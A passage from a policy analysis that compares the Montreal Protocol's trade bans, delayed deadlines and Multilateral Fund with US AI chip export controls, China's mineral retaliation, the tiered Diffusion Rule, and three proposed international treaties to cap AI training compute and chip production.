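The treaty's 1987 text, which UNEP's *Article 4* reproduces, required each party to stop importing CFCs and halons from non-parties within a year of the treaty taking effect. From 1993, it also barred developing countries in the treaty from exporting the chemicals to non-parties. Industrialised parties could still export them, but a separate article stopped them from subtracting those exports when they calculated their consumption, so every tonne they sold to a non-party counted against their own limit. In London in 1990, the parties replaced these export rules with a ban on all exports of the chemicals to non-parties from 1993.

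Article 4 also covers products. The parties listed goods that contain the chemicals, including refrigerators, car air conditioners, aerosols and fire extinguishers, and from 1993 stopped importing them from non-parties. They also had to consider banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards washed in CFC-113. The parties dropped the idea after experts advised that it was impracticable, since a clean circuit board does not show how it was washed.

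According to UNEP's amended text, a country that has not accepted the limits on a chemical counts as a non-party for that chemical, even if it has joined the rest of the treaty. This gives countries a reason to ratify each amendment. From 2033, parties to the Kigali Amendment on HFCs must stop trading HFCs with countries that have not ratified it.

The parties may also trade with a non-party as if it were a member, provided it submits its data and a meeting of the parties finds that it complies fully with the limits and trade rules. When the parties widened the trade bans in 1992, non-parties had until 31 March 1993 to show that they complied, according to a note by the Global Atmosphere Division, a British government office. The trade measures were therefore aimed at countries that rejected the limits, not at every country outside the treaty.

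### Why the last countries gained by joining

A trade ban by a handful of countries would have done little harm to outsiders and some harm to the countries imposing it. The negotiators dealt with this in UNEP's *Article 16*, which let the treaty take effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption. The United States and the European Community each used roughly 30 percent of the world's CFCs, so the treaty could hardly have started if either had stayed out. It took effect on schedule on 1 January 1989, with about 30 ratifications covering more than four-fifths of consumption.

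Barrett argues that once enough countries had joined the Montreal Protocol, the rest were better off joining too. Suppose there are ten equal countries and giving up CFCs costs each of them 4. Article 4 bans trade in certain products between members and outsiders, and a country loses 1 for each country with which it can no longer trade them. The table leaves out the benefit of a healthier ozone layer, which outsiders get too.

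| Members already in | Cost to an outsider of staying out | Cost to it of joining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 + 9 = 13 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| 7 | 7 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| 9 | 9 | 4 + 0 = 4 |

No country wants to join first, but once seven have joined, the other three follow. Payments lower that threshold. If a fund covers half the cost of giving up CFCs, then with six members joining costs 5 and staying out costs 6, so the seventh country joins by choice. The entry-into-force rule gets the group to the threshold, because no country has to act until enough have joined.

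### Who joined, and what moved them

Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* uses India as its example. India at first refused to join and planned to expand CFC production. It joined in 1992, when its potential export market was shrinking and the parties had agreed on a fund to help pay for the change. Both happened at about the same time, so it is unclear from India's case which mattered more. China joined in 1991, a year after the parties agreed on the fund.

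Mexico, Egypt, Kenya, Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand all joined the Montreal Protocol before it had a fund, so payments cannot explain their decisions. But they gave up little at first, because the protocol let developing countries increase their use of CFCs for ten years, up to a ceiling. Many had no CFC factories and would have lost their foreign suppliers by staying out, so joining also let them keep buying CFCs.

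South Korea joined the protocol in early 1992, although it used too many CFCs per person to qualify for payments, probably because it exported cars and refrigerators that the parties were about to stop importing from non-members. Taiwan could not join because it is not a member of the United Nations, but it followed the industrialised countries' timetable anyway, largely to protect its exports.

Duncan Brack, who studied the trade provisions in the 1990s, concluded that they contributed significantly to attracting members. The cases suggest, more narrowly, that they worked best on exporters and on countries that had to import their CFCs. India and China, which had large home markets and could make their own CFCs, held out until they got money.

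### Why the chip controls give China no way in

The American foreign direct product rule resembles the ban that the ozone parties dropped, because it covers goods based on how they are made. BIS can apply it without finding traces of American equipment in a chip, since nearly every advanced foundry uses American equipment.

But even if China capped its AI computing and let inspectors count every accelerator, American law would still bar Nvidia from selling it Blackwells, because the United States has accepted no such cap for China to match. Companies on the Entity List can ask BIS to remove them, and some have succeeded. A committee of officials from several departments decides. It can add a company by majority vote, but must be unanimous to remove one. The committee considers whether the company threatens American security or foreign policy, so a Chinese chipmaker cannot get off the list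 by meeting a standard that also applies to Intel.

The chip controls also mostly restrict exports. Article 4 blocked imports from outsiders as well, so an outsider's CFC factories lost their foreign customers. The chip controls keep Nvidia's best products out of China and leave Huawei with more of its home market. The closest thing to an import ban is BIS's guidance of May 2025, which warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere could break American rules. Since Huawei cannot yet make enough chips for its Chinese customers, losing foreign ones does it little harm for now.

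Barrett, writing about climate treaties, warned that blunt trade restrictions in support of an unfair agreement would lack legitimacy and might lead to a trade war. His reasoning fits the chip controls better than CFCs. No country formally challenged the ozone treaty's trade bans under world trade rules, but China filed a complaint against the chip controls at the World Trade Organization in December 2022, two months after they began. The United States replied that trade judges cannot review its national security decisions.

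### China's mineral controls

China has retaliated mainly by restricting mineral exports. Gallium and germanium are used in specialised chips, fibre-optic cables and infrared equipment, and antimony is used in ammunition and flame retardants. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals that includes dysprosium and terbium, small amounts of which keep the magnets in electric motors working at high temperatures.

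| Date | China's measure | What came shortly before | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium exports | Dutch and Japanese rules on chipmaking tools | In force |
| September 2024 | Licences for antimony exports | None as direct | In force |
| December 2024 | Ban on selling all three, and superhard materials, to the United States; stricter checks on graphite | American controls on memory and tools | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |
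| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths; sales ban on 16 American organisations | Trump's worldwide tariffs | Licences in force; sales ban suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| October 2025 | Controls on five more rare earths, some battery materials, and goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths | American rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |

China announced its December 2024 ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States the day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory. The notice also made it illegal to pass these minerals from China to American buyers through another country. A separate clause bans exports of any dual-use item (one with both civilian and military uses) to the American military. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that China never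 suspended this clause.

China's October 2025 rules came closest to copying the American system. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to export a product if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of its value. China would also have reviewed sales case by case if the materials were for making chips at 14 nanometres or below. In effect, Chinese officials could have demanded a say over exports by TSMC's or Intel's suppliers, much as BIS has a say over TSMC's own exports.

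Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in South Korea on 30 October 2025. China suspended the October rules and the December ban, and the United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries and cut some tariffs. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) describes the suspensions of the subsidiaries rule and the rare earth rules as an exchange. The law firm also points out that the American rule has not been repealed and that BIS can bring it back without further notice.

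The suspensions were due to run out in November 2026. On 9 November China extended the one on rare earths to 10 January 2027, when the tariff truce also ends. On 24 November it extended the one on gallium, germanium and antimony to 27 January. In VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American policy institute, says China has only suspended restrictions aimed at the United States and has not dismantled its system of controls. *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), from the small newsletter Global Rift, likewise notes that the April 2025 licensing requirements still cover dysprosium and terbium.

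The dates had not changed by early December, but a new dispute had begun. The day after the second extension, the United States announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods over excess manufacturing capacity. China's Commerce Ministry asked for talks and reserved the right to respond. Trump and Xi were due to meet in Miami in December.

### Effects on prices, supply and American policy

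Prices outside China rose sharply. In Europe, germanium rose from a little over $1,000 a kilogram at the start of 2023 to nearly $5,000 in September 2025. The price of antimony more than tripled during 2024, to almost $40,000 a tonne. The European price of dysprosium tripled to about $850 a kilogram within a month of the April 2025 licence requirement, but the price stayed far lower inside China. Other causes contributed, including stockpiling and strong demand for ammunition, but the gap between Chinese and foreign dysprosium prices is hard to explain without the controls.

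The ban on exports to the United States was easier to get around. Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025) reports that it caused shortages and led some companies to route shipments through third countries. Between December 2024 and April 2025, the United States imported more than 3,800 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico, about as much as in the previous three years combined. Much of this was probably Chinese. China therefore had the same problem with minerals rerouted through Thailand that the United States has with chips rerouted through Malaysia.

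The rare earth licences did more damage because they applied to every country. In May 2025 China exported about 1,200 tonnes of rare earth magnets, 74 percent less than a year earlier, and only 46 tonnes went to the United States. Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week because it ran short of magnets. Exports recovered to about 3,200 tonnes in June, after the Chinese and US governments agreed on faster licensing.

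The metals are a tiny part of the American economy. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium would reduce US output by $3.4 billion, or about 0.01 percent. China's leverage comes from the other production that stops without the metals. A car contains perhaps $100 worth of rare earth magnets, and Ford could not finish its cars without them.

American policy changed several times while the controls were in force. In May 2025 the United States cut its tariffs on China from 145 to 30 percent. In July it withdrew a restriction on chip design software that it had imposed in late May. That month it also agreed to license the H20, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the chip was part of the bargain over magnets. It suspended the rule on subsidiaries within weeks of China's October announcement.

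The Business Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says that the Chinese controls helped make Washington back down. The rule on subsidiaries is the clearest case, because each side suspended its measure as part of the same deal. The H20 case is less clear, because Nvidia had been lobbying for the chip's return and some officials wanted to keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips. The tariffs were also hurting American importers, so Trump might have cut them even without a magnet shortage.

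The United States has also started paying for its own supply of rare earths. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare earth mine, and guaranteed it $110 a kilogram for its main product for ten years, well above the market price at the time. Without such a guarantee, a company would hesitate to build a refinery that China could make unprofitable by lifting its controls. The Montreal Protocol's timetable gave makers of CFC substitutes a similar assurance.

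### Why China could retaliate and ozone outsiders could not

The ten-country example helps explain the difference. When nine countries have joined, the one outside loses trade with nine partners, while each member loses trade with only one. The outsider could retaliate by refusing to sell the members some other good, but it would lose far more than they would. It can also end the dispute easily by joining, and may receive money for doing so.

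Few states deny chips to China, and those that do depend on it for materials. China makes 99 percent of the world's primary gallium and about 80 percent of its natural graphite, according to US Geological Survey figures cited by The Business Times. Countries outside the Montreal Protocol had no comparable leverage. The parties were trying to give up CFCs, so an outsider that refused to sell them CFCs would have helped them meet their targets.

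India and China had some leverage over the ozone treaty because their growing use of CFCs could have cancelled out other countries' cuts. They used it to get better terms, which led to the Multilateral Fund. China cannot use minerals to get better terms inside the chip controls, because there is no membership to negotiate over. It can only make the controls more expensive for the United States and try to have particular rules withdrawn.

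### Whether mutual leverage holds the controls in place

Many commentators now describe a balance in which the United States would lose minerals if it tightened its chip rules much, and China would lose chips and markets if it tightened its mineral rules. Some of the evidence supports them. Each side has kept its harshest recent rules suspended, with matching end dates in January. In The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, Zhao Minghao of Fudan University says Beijing keeps "a re-escalation switch" in case the next American chip rule goes further.

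The November 2026 rule on rented computing is strong evidence, though from a single case, that China's leverage over minerals does not prevent serious new restrictions. The United States issued the rule during the truce, days before a summit. The Institute for Progress had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would rent a third of its computing and get another 7 percent through smuggling, so the rule and the smuggling investigations threaten close to two-fifths of the total. China threatened countermeasures, but eight days after the rule came out it extended its suspension of the gallium ban. It could have retaliated without announcing anything by letting the suspension expire.

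China had other reasons to wait. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, told Bloomberg that Beijing was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted, and still had many options. Xi also wants calm before a Communist Party congress in 2027. Alicia Garcia Herrero of the bank Natixis said in an article carried by NDTV that reimposing the rare earth controls would end the truce. If so, China would lose too much by reimposing them over any single chip rule. That would let the United States tighten its chip controls in small steps, as long as each step harms China less than losing the truce would.

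China might respond differently to a larger step. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that the MATCH Act, the bill on allies' chipmaking tools, is likely to be "a pretty big red line" for China. The softened version could still reach Trump as part of the defence bill around the time the truce expires. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects more tit-for-tat measures after the new Congress meets in January, and expects China to use rare earths again.

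Each country's leverage also weakens as the other develops its own supply. Washington will have less to fear from another round of Chinese export licences when American refineries can supply enough dysprosium, and Beijing will have less reason to trade minerals for Nvidia's products once SMIC and CXMT can supply enough chips and memory. Neither is likely within the next year or two, but both governments are spending heavily to reach that point first.

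For now, Beijing faces most of the deadline pressure. It must decide whether to renew or end its suspensions of restrictions on rare earths by 10 January, and on gallium, germanium and antimony by 27 January. Data centres that rent significant computing to Chinese companies do not need American licences until 17 February, so Beijing must make both decisions before it knows how strictly BIS will enforce that rule. Another short extension would give it time to find out.

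## Unequal obligations: paying for restraint or ranking buyers

China cannot join the chip controls, but the United States has offered most other countries some access to its best chips, on terms that depend on how much it trusts them. The Montreal Protocol also set different terms for different countries, but it gave poorer ones money and extra time to reach the same end point as everyone else. The United States instead ranks buyers and asks lower-ranked ones to guard chips that American companies use without limit.

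### Who gets the later deadlines

Under the test reproduced in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*, a developing country qualified for a delay if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the original CFCs and halons per person each year, weighted by ozone depletion potential. It could then postpone its cuts for ten years and increase its use in the meantime, up to the same 0.3 kilograms. Reinstein calls this limit a trigger in his ADST interview, because a country that exceeded it early would lose its delay. Article 5 countries had to freeze their CFC use in 1999, halve it by 2005 and end it by 2010, 14 years after the industrialised countries did.

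The ceiling of 0.3 kilograms per person left plenty of room for growth. India had about 870 million people in 1990 and China more than 1.1 billion, so together they could have used some 600,000 tonnes a year, more than half of world use in 1986. Reinstein remembers the delay as being about "future construction", since most poor countries had few factories to convert. But India and China already made CFCs, which is why the other parties needed them in the treaty.

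Developing countries qualified for Article 5 status based on how much of the chemicals they used, not on their alliances. The United Arab Emirates, one of the world's richest countries per person, still has that status. Under the Kigali Amendment on HFCs, it and India are among the countries with the latest timetable, which starts with a freeze in 2028, four years after China's.

### What the Multilateral Fund pays for

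The parties created the Multilateral Fund in London in June 1990 to pay the "agreed incremental costs" of Article 5 countries. These are the extra costs of meeting the treaty's limits compared with carrying on as before. They are "agreed" because the fund's Executive Committee has to accept the figure.

The current rules for HFCs, which the Multilateral Fund (2025) describes in its report to the parties, show how this works for a factory. Suppose an Indian company puts 50 tonnes of HFC-134a a year into 500,000 refrigerators and wants to switch to isobutane, which barely warms the climate but burns easily:

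| Item | Cost | Does the fund count it? |
|---|---|---|
| Charging machines, gas detectors and ventilation | $350,000 | Yes |
| A longer assembly line that the owner wanted anyway | $100,000 | No |
| Safer electrical parts, at 40 cents a refrigerator for one year | $200,000 | Yes |
| Total the fund would pay | $550,000 | |

This example uses invented costs but the fund's actual ceilings. For household refrigerators, the fund pays at most $13.76 for each kilogram of HFC the factory gives up, of which no more than $5.75 can be for running costs. This factory could therefore receive up to $688,000. If its eligible costs came to $800,000, the company or its government would have to pay the remaining $112,000.

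When a chemical plant closes, the fund can also pay for lost profits, laid-off workers and dismantling. The amounts are negotiable. According to Down To Earth's *To fix the hole* (2000), India asked for $250 million to end CFC production, and the World Bank estimated that India needed $179 million. The committee approved $82 million over ten years for four companies, or about $3.60 for each kilogram of annual output they gave up.

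The limit to "incremental" costs has also kept projects out. A laboratory in Hyderabad wanted $2.8 million to develop its own process for making HFC-134a, but the fund's officials deferred the project because it would set up a new plant instead of replacing an old one. India Environment Portal's *Monkeying with money* complains that the fund was willing to pay as long as India bought its technology from multinationals. The rule stops countries from charging ordinary industrial growth to the fund, but it favoured companies that already had substitutes to sell.

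From 1991 to the end of 2025, donors pledged $5.14 billion to the fund and the committee approved $4.49 billion, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. The fund counts more than 10,000 projects in 144 countries and about 510,000 ODP-tonnes of production and consumption eliminated, or less than $9 of approved funding per ODP-kilogram. Asia and the Pacific have received about three-fifths of the money.

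Donors are becoming less generous. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, including $335 million carried over from earlier years (allAfrica's *Rwanda*). The previous three-year budget was a record $965 million, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The treaty's technical panel had estimated that 2027–2029 would require at least $1.23 billion, allAfrica reported during the talks.

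### Why India and China waited

According to Sunstein, India and China argued that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had used more than 90 percent of its CFCs. By those figures, use per person was at least 27 times as high in those countries as elsewhere. Both governments objected to paying to repair damage they had hardly caused.

Developing countries wanted more than money. Western companies were patenting the substitutes, and the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that developing countries would not join the protocol unless they could make the new chemicals themselves instead of only buying them. The companies did not want to hand over years of research and then compete with the factories it made possible.

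The two sides settled at the London meeting. Washington made a last-minute concession on technological assistance, according to a New York Times report in the Roanoke Times (1990). Maneka Gandhi, India's environment minister, said she would urge her government to join the protocol, a day after China's delegates made a similar announcement. She later told the Indian parliament that the parties had promised to take "every practicable step" to make ozone-safe technology available (Rajya Sabha (1990)).

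Some donors tied their contributions to whether India and China joined. Britain offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other large consumers joined (UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*). The fund was to have $160 million for its first three years, or $240 million if India and China joined. Sunstein gives the initial sum as $400 million, which is closer to what American officials wanted for the following three years.

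The money came slowly. The UN's environment chief complained to the Los Angeles Times (1991) that by April 1991 the industrialised countries had paid only about $3 million of the $54 million due for the year. China joined that June anyway. *The phase continues* (Sharma, 1995) reports that four years later India had received just over $10 million of the roughly $2 billion it had expected.

The London amendment made an unreliable donor matter less by tying the developing countries' duties to the donors' performance. Article 5 now says that these countries' ability to comply "will depend upon" finance and the transfer of technology. A country that cannot comply because the help was inadequate can notify the Secretariat, and the other parties may not start proceedings against it until they have met to consider its case. India and China also had no cuts to make until 1999, so they could join and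 wait to see whether the donors paid.

*Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010) attributes the treaty's success to the negotiations over the fund and technology, though India also faced a shrinking export market by then.

### Three groups of buyers

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced, would have required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere and then sorted the world into three groups:

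| Group | Members | Terms for advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | The United States and 18 others, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | No cap |
| Middle group | Most other countries, including India, Poland, Switzerland, Israel, Singapore and the Gulf states | 790 million TPP per country for 2025–2027, about 50,000 H100s |
| Countries of concern | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and about 20 others | Presumption of denial |

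A government in the middle group could double its country's cap, to about 100,000 H100s, by signing an agreement to align its export controls and technology security with Washington's. A local company could apply for approved status and buy up to about 320,000 over two years if it met American standards for protecting its data centres, vetted its staff and reported on its chips. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer each year did not count towards the cap, so the rule would have had little effect on most universities and hospitals.

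Cloud companies from the allied group could also build in the middle group, but they had to keep at least three-quarters of their AI computing in allied countries and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside them. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American company with a million H100s could therefore have put at most 70,000 in India.

The default cap was the same for every country, which allowed India one H100 for about every 29,000 people and Estonia one for every 27. The Montreal Protocol set its ceiling per person, so a large country could use more in total than a small one. The chip caps make more sense as a way to stop any one country from gathering enough chips to train the most advanced models, since the number needed doesn't depend on a country's population.

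### What has stood in their place

The November 2026 rule formally repealed the three groups. The Legal 500 counts about 45 countries to which exports of advanced chips now need a licence, whoever the buyer is. Exports to about 40 of them already needed one, because BIS had listed those countries for national security concerns, missile technology or an American arms embargo. The other five, including Malaysia and Singapore, are covered because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there. None of the 45 has a fixed cap.

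| Country | January 2025 rule | Since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | No cap | No licence needed |
| India | Capped | No licence needed |
| Malaysia | Capped | Licence, except for companies with American headquarters |
| UAE | Capped | Licence with approval presumed, and none for listed buyers |
| China | Presumption of denial | Licence, with the H200 and weaker chips judged case by case |

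Every country in the table still needs a licence for a data centre that rents significant computing to Chinese companies. India has gained most from the change because it went from a cap to no general licence requirement.

The UAE's terms date from July 2026, when BIS amended its country groups. Officials now approve sales of advanced chips to the country by default, and no licence is needed when the recipient and every user are on a list of approved organisations. The UAE can also use a wider licence exception for some other sensitive goods, according to The Legal 500, which describes no similar terms for Saudi Arabia or Qatar. Both countries have long been on BIS's missile technology list.

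The UAE gave a lot in return. G42, its main AI company, agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In May 2025 the government promised to tighten its controls against diversion and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it builds at home with American chips. That November the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. Measured by TPP, G42's allowance equals about 119,000 H100s, more than twice what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed the whole UAE by default. Under the Montreal Protocol, rich countries paid poorer ones that accepted limits, whereas here the favoured buyer invests in the seller's country.

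Ownership also matters more under the chip controls than it did under the Montreal Protocol. American-owned data centres in Malaysia do not need the licence that their local competitors do. The Protocol's Multilateral Fund favours local firms instead. It gives small refrigeration firms 32 percent more per kilogram but excludes any firm that a multinational owns even in part.

### India's two offers

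In 1990 India was a poor country outside the Montreal Protocol, and in 2025 it was a large, friendly buyer of AI chips. Both times, it was asked to take on obligations in return for something it wanted.

| | Ozone treaty, 1990 | Diffusion Rule, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| India's duty | Give up CFCs | Keep American chips away from China and other barred users |
| Same duty for the states proposing it? | Yes, and sooner | No cap on their own chips |
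| What India would get | Later deadlines, conversion costs and help with technology | The right to buy a limited number of chips at full price |
| Who decided the amount | A committee with as many members from developing countries as from industrialised ones | American officials |
| If the other side broke its promise | India could ask to be excused | India had no remedy |

The committee has seven members from each side. China and the United States both sat on it in 2025, and India had a seat the year before.

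The 2025 offer would have covered the Indian government's immediate plans, since its AI programme was then buying fewer than 20,000 accelerators for researchers and start-ups, but not the plans of private companies. Reliance Industries was reportedly planning a data centre of up to 3 gigawatts, which could power well over a million H100s. To build it, Reliance would have needed special approval from Washington or an American partner.

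The US government had reasons to be cautious about India. An Indian drug company reportedly sent Russia more than 1,000 servers designed for Nvidia's best chips in 2024. But a cap on the whole country is a crude response to one company's exports, because it would also have restricted Indian companies that had never exported chips.

### Objections from the middle group

The rule placed ten EU members among the close allies and 17 in the middle group. On the day it came out, two European commissioners protested that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The rule would have put a licensing border between Germany and Poland, inside the EU's single market. Polish ministers were especially annoyed, because Poland was spending a larger share of its income on defence than any other NATO member. Being an ally was evidently not enough to earn a place in the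 top group, and the rule set no score that a government could work towards.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued in February 2025 that customers in the middle group would turn to China instead of building on American technology if they feared running short of chips later. Microsoft had data centres to fill in those countries, but its argument does not depend on that. Buyers plan years ahead, and a cap that looks generous in 2025 can seriously constrain them by 2027.

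Developing countries also objected to unequal status in 1990. American officials wanted a bigger say in running the ozone fund because the United States would pay a quarter of it. Stephen Yong of Malaysia replied that developing countries would not accept "environmental colonialism", the Los Angeles Times reported. The parties then split the fund's committee equally between developed and developing countries. Singaporean and Malaysian companies that object to the current chip rules can write to BIS during its comment period.

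### Could chips be the payment?

The Diffusion Rule offered to double a government's chip cap in return for security commitments. A broader bargain might give countries reliable access to chips if they reported large data centres, admitted inspectors or tested powerful models before release. The nearest precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which promises states help with civilian nuclear technology if they give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections. India has never joined, because the treaty lets five states keep their weapons. Yet in 2008 it accepted inspectors at its civilian reactors in return for nuclear fuel and technology. India may therefore accept unequal terms if it values the technology enough.

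Chips have one advantage over money as an incentive. Once the fund has paid for a factory's conversion, it has little hold over the owner, but a country that wants new chips every year has a continuing reason to keep its promises. The supplier can break its promise just as easily, though. Suppose that access to American chips is worth 10 to a country, the security duties reduce that value by 2, and Chinese chips without those duties are worth 5. If the country is sure of its access, the American offer is worth 8 and it accepts. If it thinks there is only a 60 percent chance that Washington will keep supplying it, the offer is worth 4 (0.6 × 10 − 2) and it buys from Huawei. Huawei currently has few chips to export, so Washington can be unreliable without losing many buyers.

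Malaysia's experience will not reassure other governments. Malaysia introduced re-export permits under American pressure, and 16 months later BIS added it to the list of countries that need a licence. BIS may still reward better enforcement, but it has not told Malaysia what standard to reach. By contrast, a refrigerator maker knows roughly what to expect from the ozone fund before it spends anything, because the fund sets ceilings per kilogram.

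Whether chips make sense as compensation also depends on what countries must do in return. If governments wanted to limit the world's AI computing, compensating countries with chips would be like compensating India with CFCs for giving up CFCs. Duties such as reporting accidents or admitting inspectors do not have this problem, because a country can carry them out while its computing grows.

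## Proposals for chip limits that bind every producer

Governments could in principle set a common limit on chips, with inspectors counting American clusters as well as Chinese ones. Three published designs are detailed enough to test against the eight conditions. They draw mainly on nuclear treaties, and only one would clearly bind the United States and China on the same terms.

### A ceiling on training runs

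The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that thinks artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task, could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades. Every member would accept the same limits. The United States and China would form the initial Executive Council, and either could veto any decision.

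The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Meta used 38 times that limit to train the largest version of Llama 3.1 in 2024. Developers planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. People could keep using existing models, but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations.

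Inspectors cannot see a training run directly, so the draft also controls the chips. Members would have 120 days to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, then update the list at least every 90 days. That threshold is about 253,000 TPP, roughly 1/47 of the 12 million TPP at which BIS's rule on renting applies. A cluster also counts if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. An H20 has 96 gigabytes, so 14 of them would be enough, whereas H20s probably wouldn't trigger the BIS threshold in any number.

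Inspectors would watch the declared clusters continuously and follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. The Executive Council could cap the world's yearly chip output, although the draft gives no figure. Members would also have to restrict research into better training methods and chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, without the research limits, a ceiling of 10²⁴ would have to drop to about 4 × 10²¹ after five years to have the same effect.

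Non-member states would find it very hard to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. Members could impose sanctions on a state they believed was building superintelligence and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. A member could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or destroy its large clusters.

### Chips for states that regulate AI

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" based on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members of that treaty may export nuclear material only under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. In Belfield's version, a new International AI Agency would set safety and security standards for training the most powerful models, and members would sell large quantities of the best AI chips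 only to states that met those standards.

Members would have to regulate their own developers to the agency's standards and keep track of their chips. Belfield would start extra government scrutiny at 10²⁶ operations and expects that threshold to rise so that it covers only a few models. The largest Llama 3.1 model would fall below the starting threshold. Regulators could stop a training run they judged too dangerous, but a compliant member could buy as many chips as it liked.

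He would add the checks to the present export controls in stages. Suppliers would first give each advanced chip an identity number and record its transfers in a registry. He thinks the registry could begin with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Later, auditors would inspect a random sample of chips, and chips would carry features such as location checks or a lock that several governments must open before a large training run can start. A state that failed the standards would lose access to new chips until it complied.

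### Quotas on chip production

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the Montreal Protocol's method. The paper, which grew out of the volunteer research programme AI Safety Camp, collects mechanisms for a "pause button" on large training runs, including a limit on how many high-performance chips the world makes. Producing countries would agree on quotas and divide them among their manufacturers, much as the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets yearly quotas for making controlled drugs.

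The paper suggests the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan as examples of producers that would set quotas, and leaves out China. It doesn't propose a number for the cap but suggests several possible units, including computing density, memory bandwidth and scores on standard speed tests. It also cites thresholds for closer scrutiny from other proposals, such as a training run of 10²⁵ operations or a cluster that performs 10²⁰ operations a second, which would take about 100,000 H100s.

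Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that factories log every batch of wafers and that inspectors compare the logs with output and shipping records. Cloud companies would have to identify customers who rent a lot of computing. Chips would stop, or slow down sharply, after a set number of operations unless their owner obtained a new licence. The researchers think manufacturers could add a basic version of this limit to existing chips through a software update within a year, but skilled users might disable it. A developer could also split one large run into many small ones that each stay under the limit. States outside the agreement would face export controls and purchase quotas, and the paper describes no way for them to earn better terms.

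### How the designs do on the eight conditions

| Condition | MIRI draft | Secure Chips Agreement | Production quotas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared gain from restraint | Only if both powers fear superintelligence enough | Among members, but probably not for China | Only if every producer joins |
| Producers' interests | Worse than now | Similar to now | Possibly better, if scarcity raises prices |
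| Countable quantity | Yes | Chips are counted, but without a total | Yes, once members choose a unit |
| Reporting and detection | Much better, except for small clusters | Better, mostly for new chips | Better, especially at the factory |
| Few ways around | Covers old chips and renting | Leaves old and Chinese chips outside | Covers renting, but not Chinese chips unless China joins |
| Acceptable substitutes | Existing models and specialised AI | Members need none | None |
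| Limits that tighten and last | No expiry date, but no timetable | No timetable | No timetable |
| Drawing outsiders in | Access to chips, but no fund | Access to chips for states allowed to join | Penalties only |

A limit on both countries can benefit both, whereas denying chips to one does not. In the earlier chip example, country B gained 7 from a batch of chips, 4 from using them and 3 from catching up with A. Suppose instead that A and B each use a batch, and each batch adds *d* to the damage both expect from AI. Their gains in strength cancel out, leaving each with 4 − 2*d*, so both would be better off without the chips if *d* is above 2. Each would still gain by cheating, however, unless *d* is at least 7. When *d* is between 2 and 7, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, which a treaty can solve if it detects cheating. When *d* is below 2, both do better with the chips and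 have no reason to agree to a limit. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government is worried enough to halt AI development.

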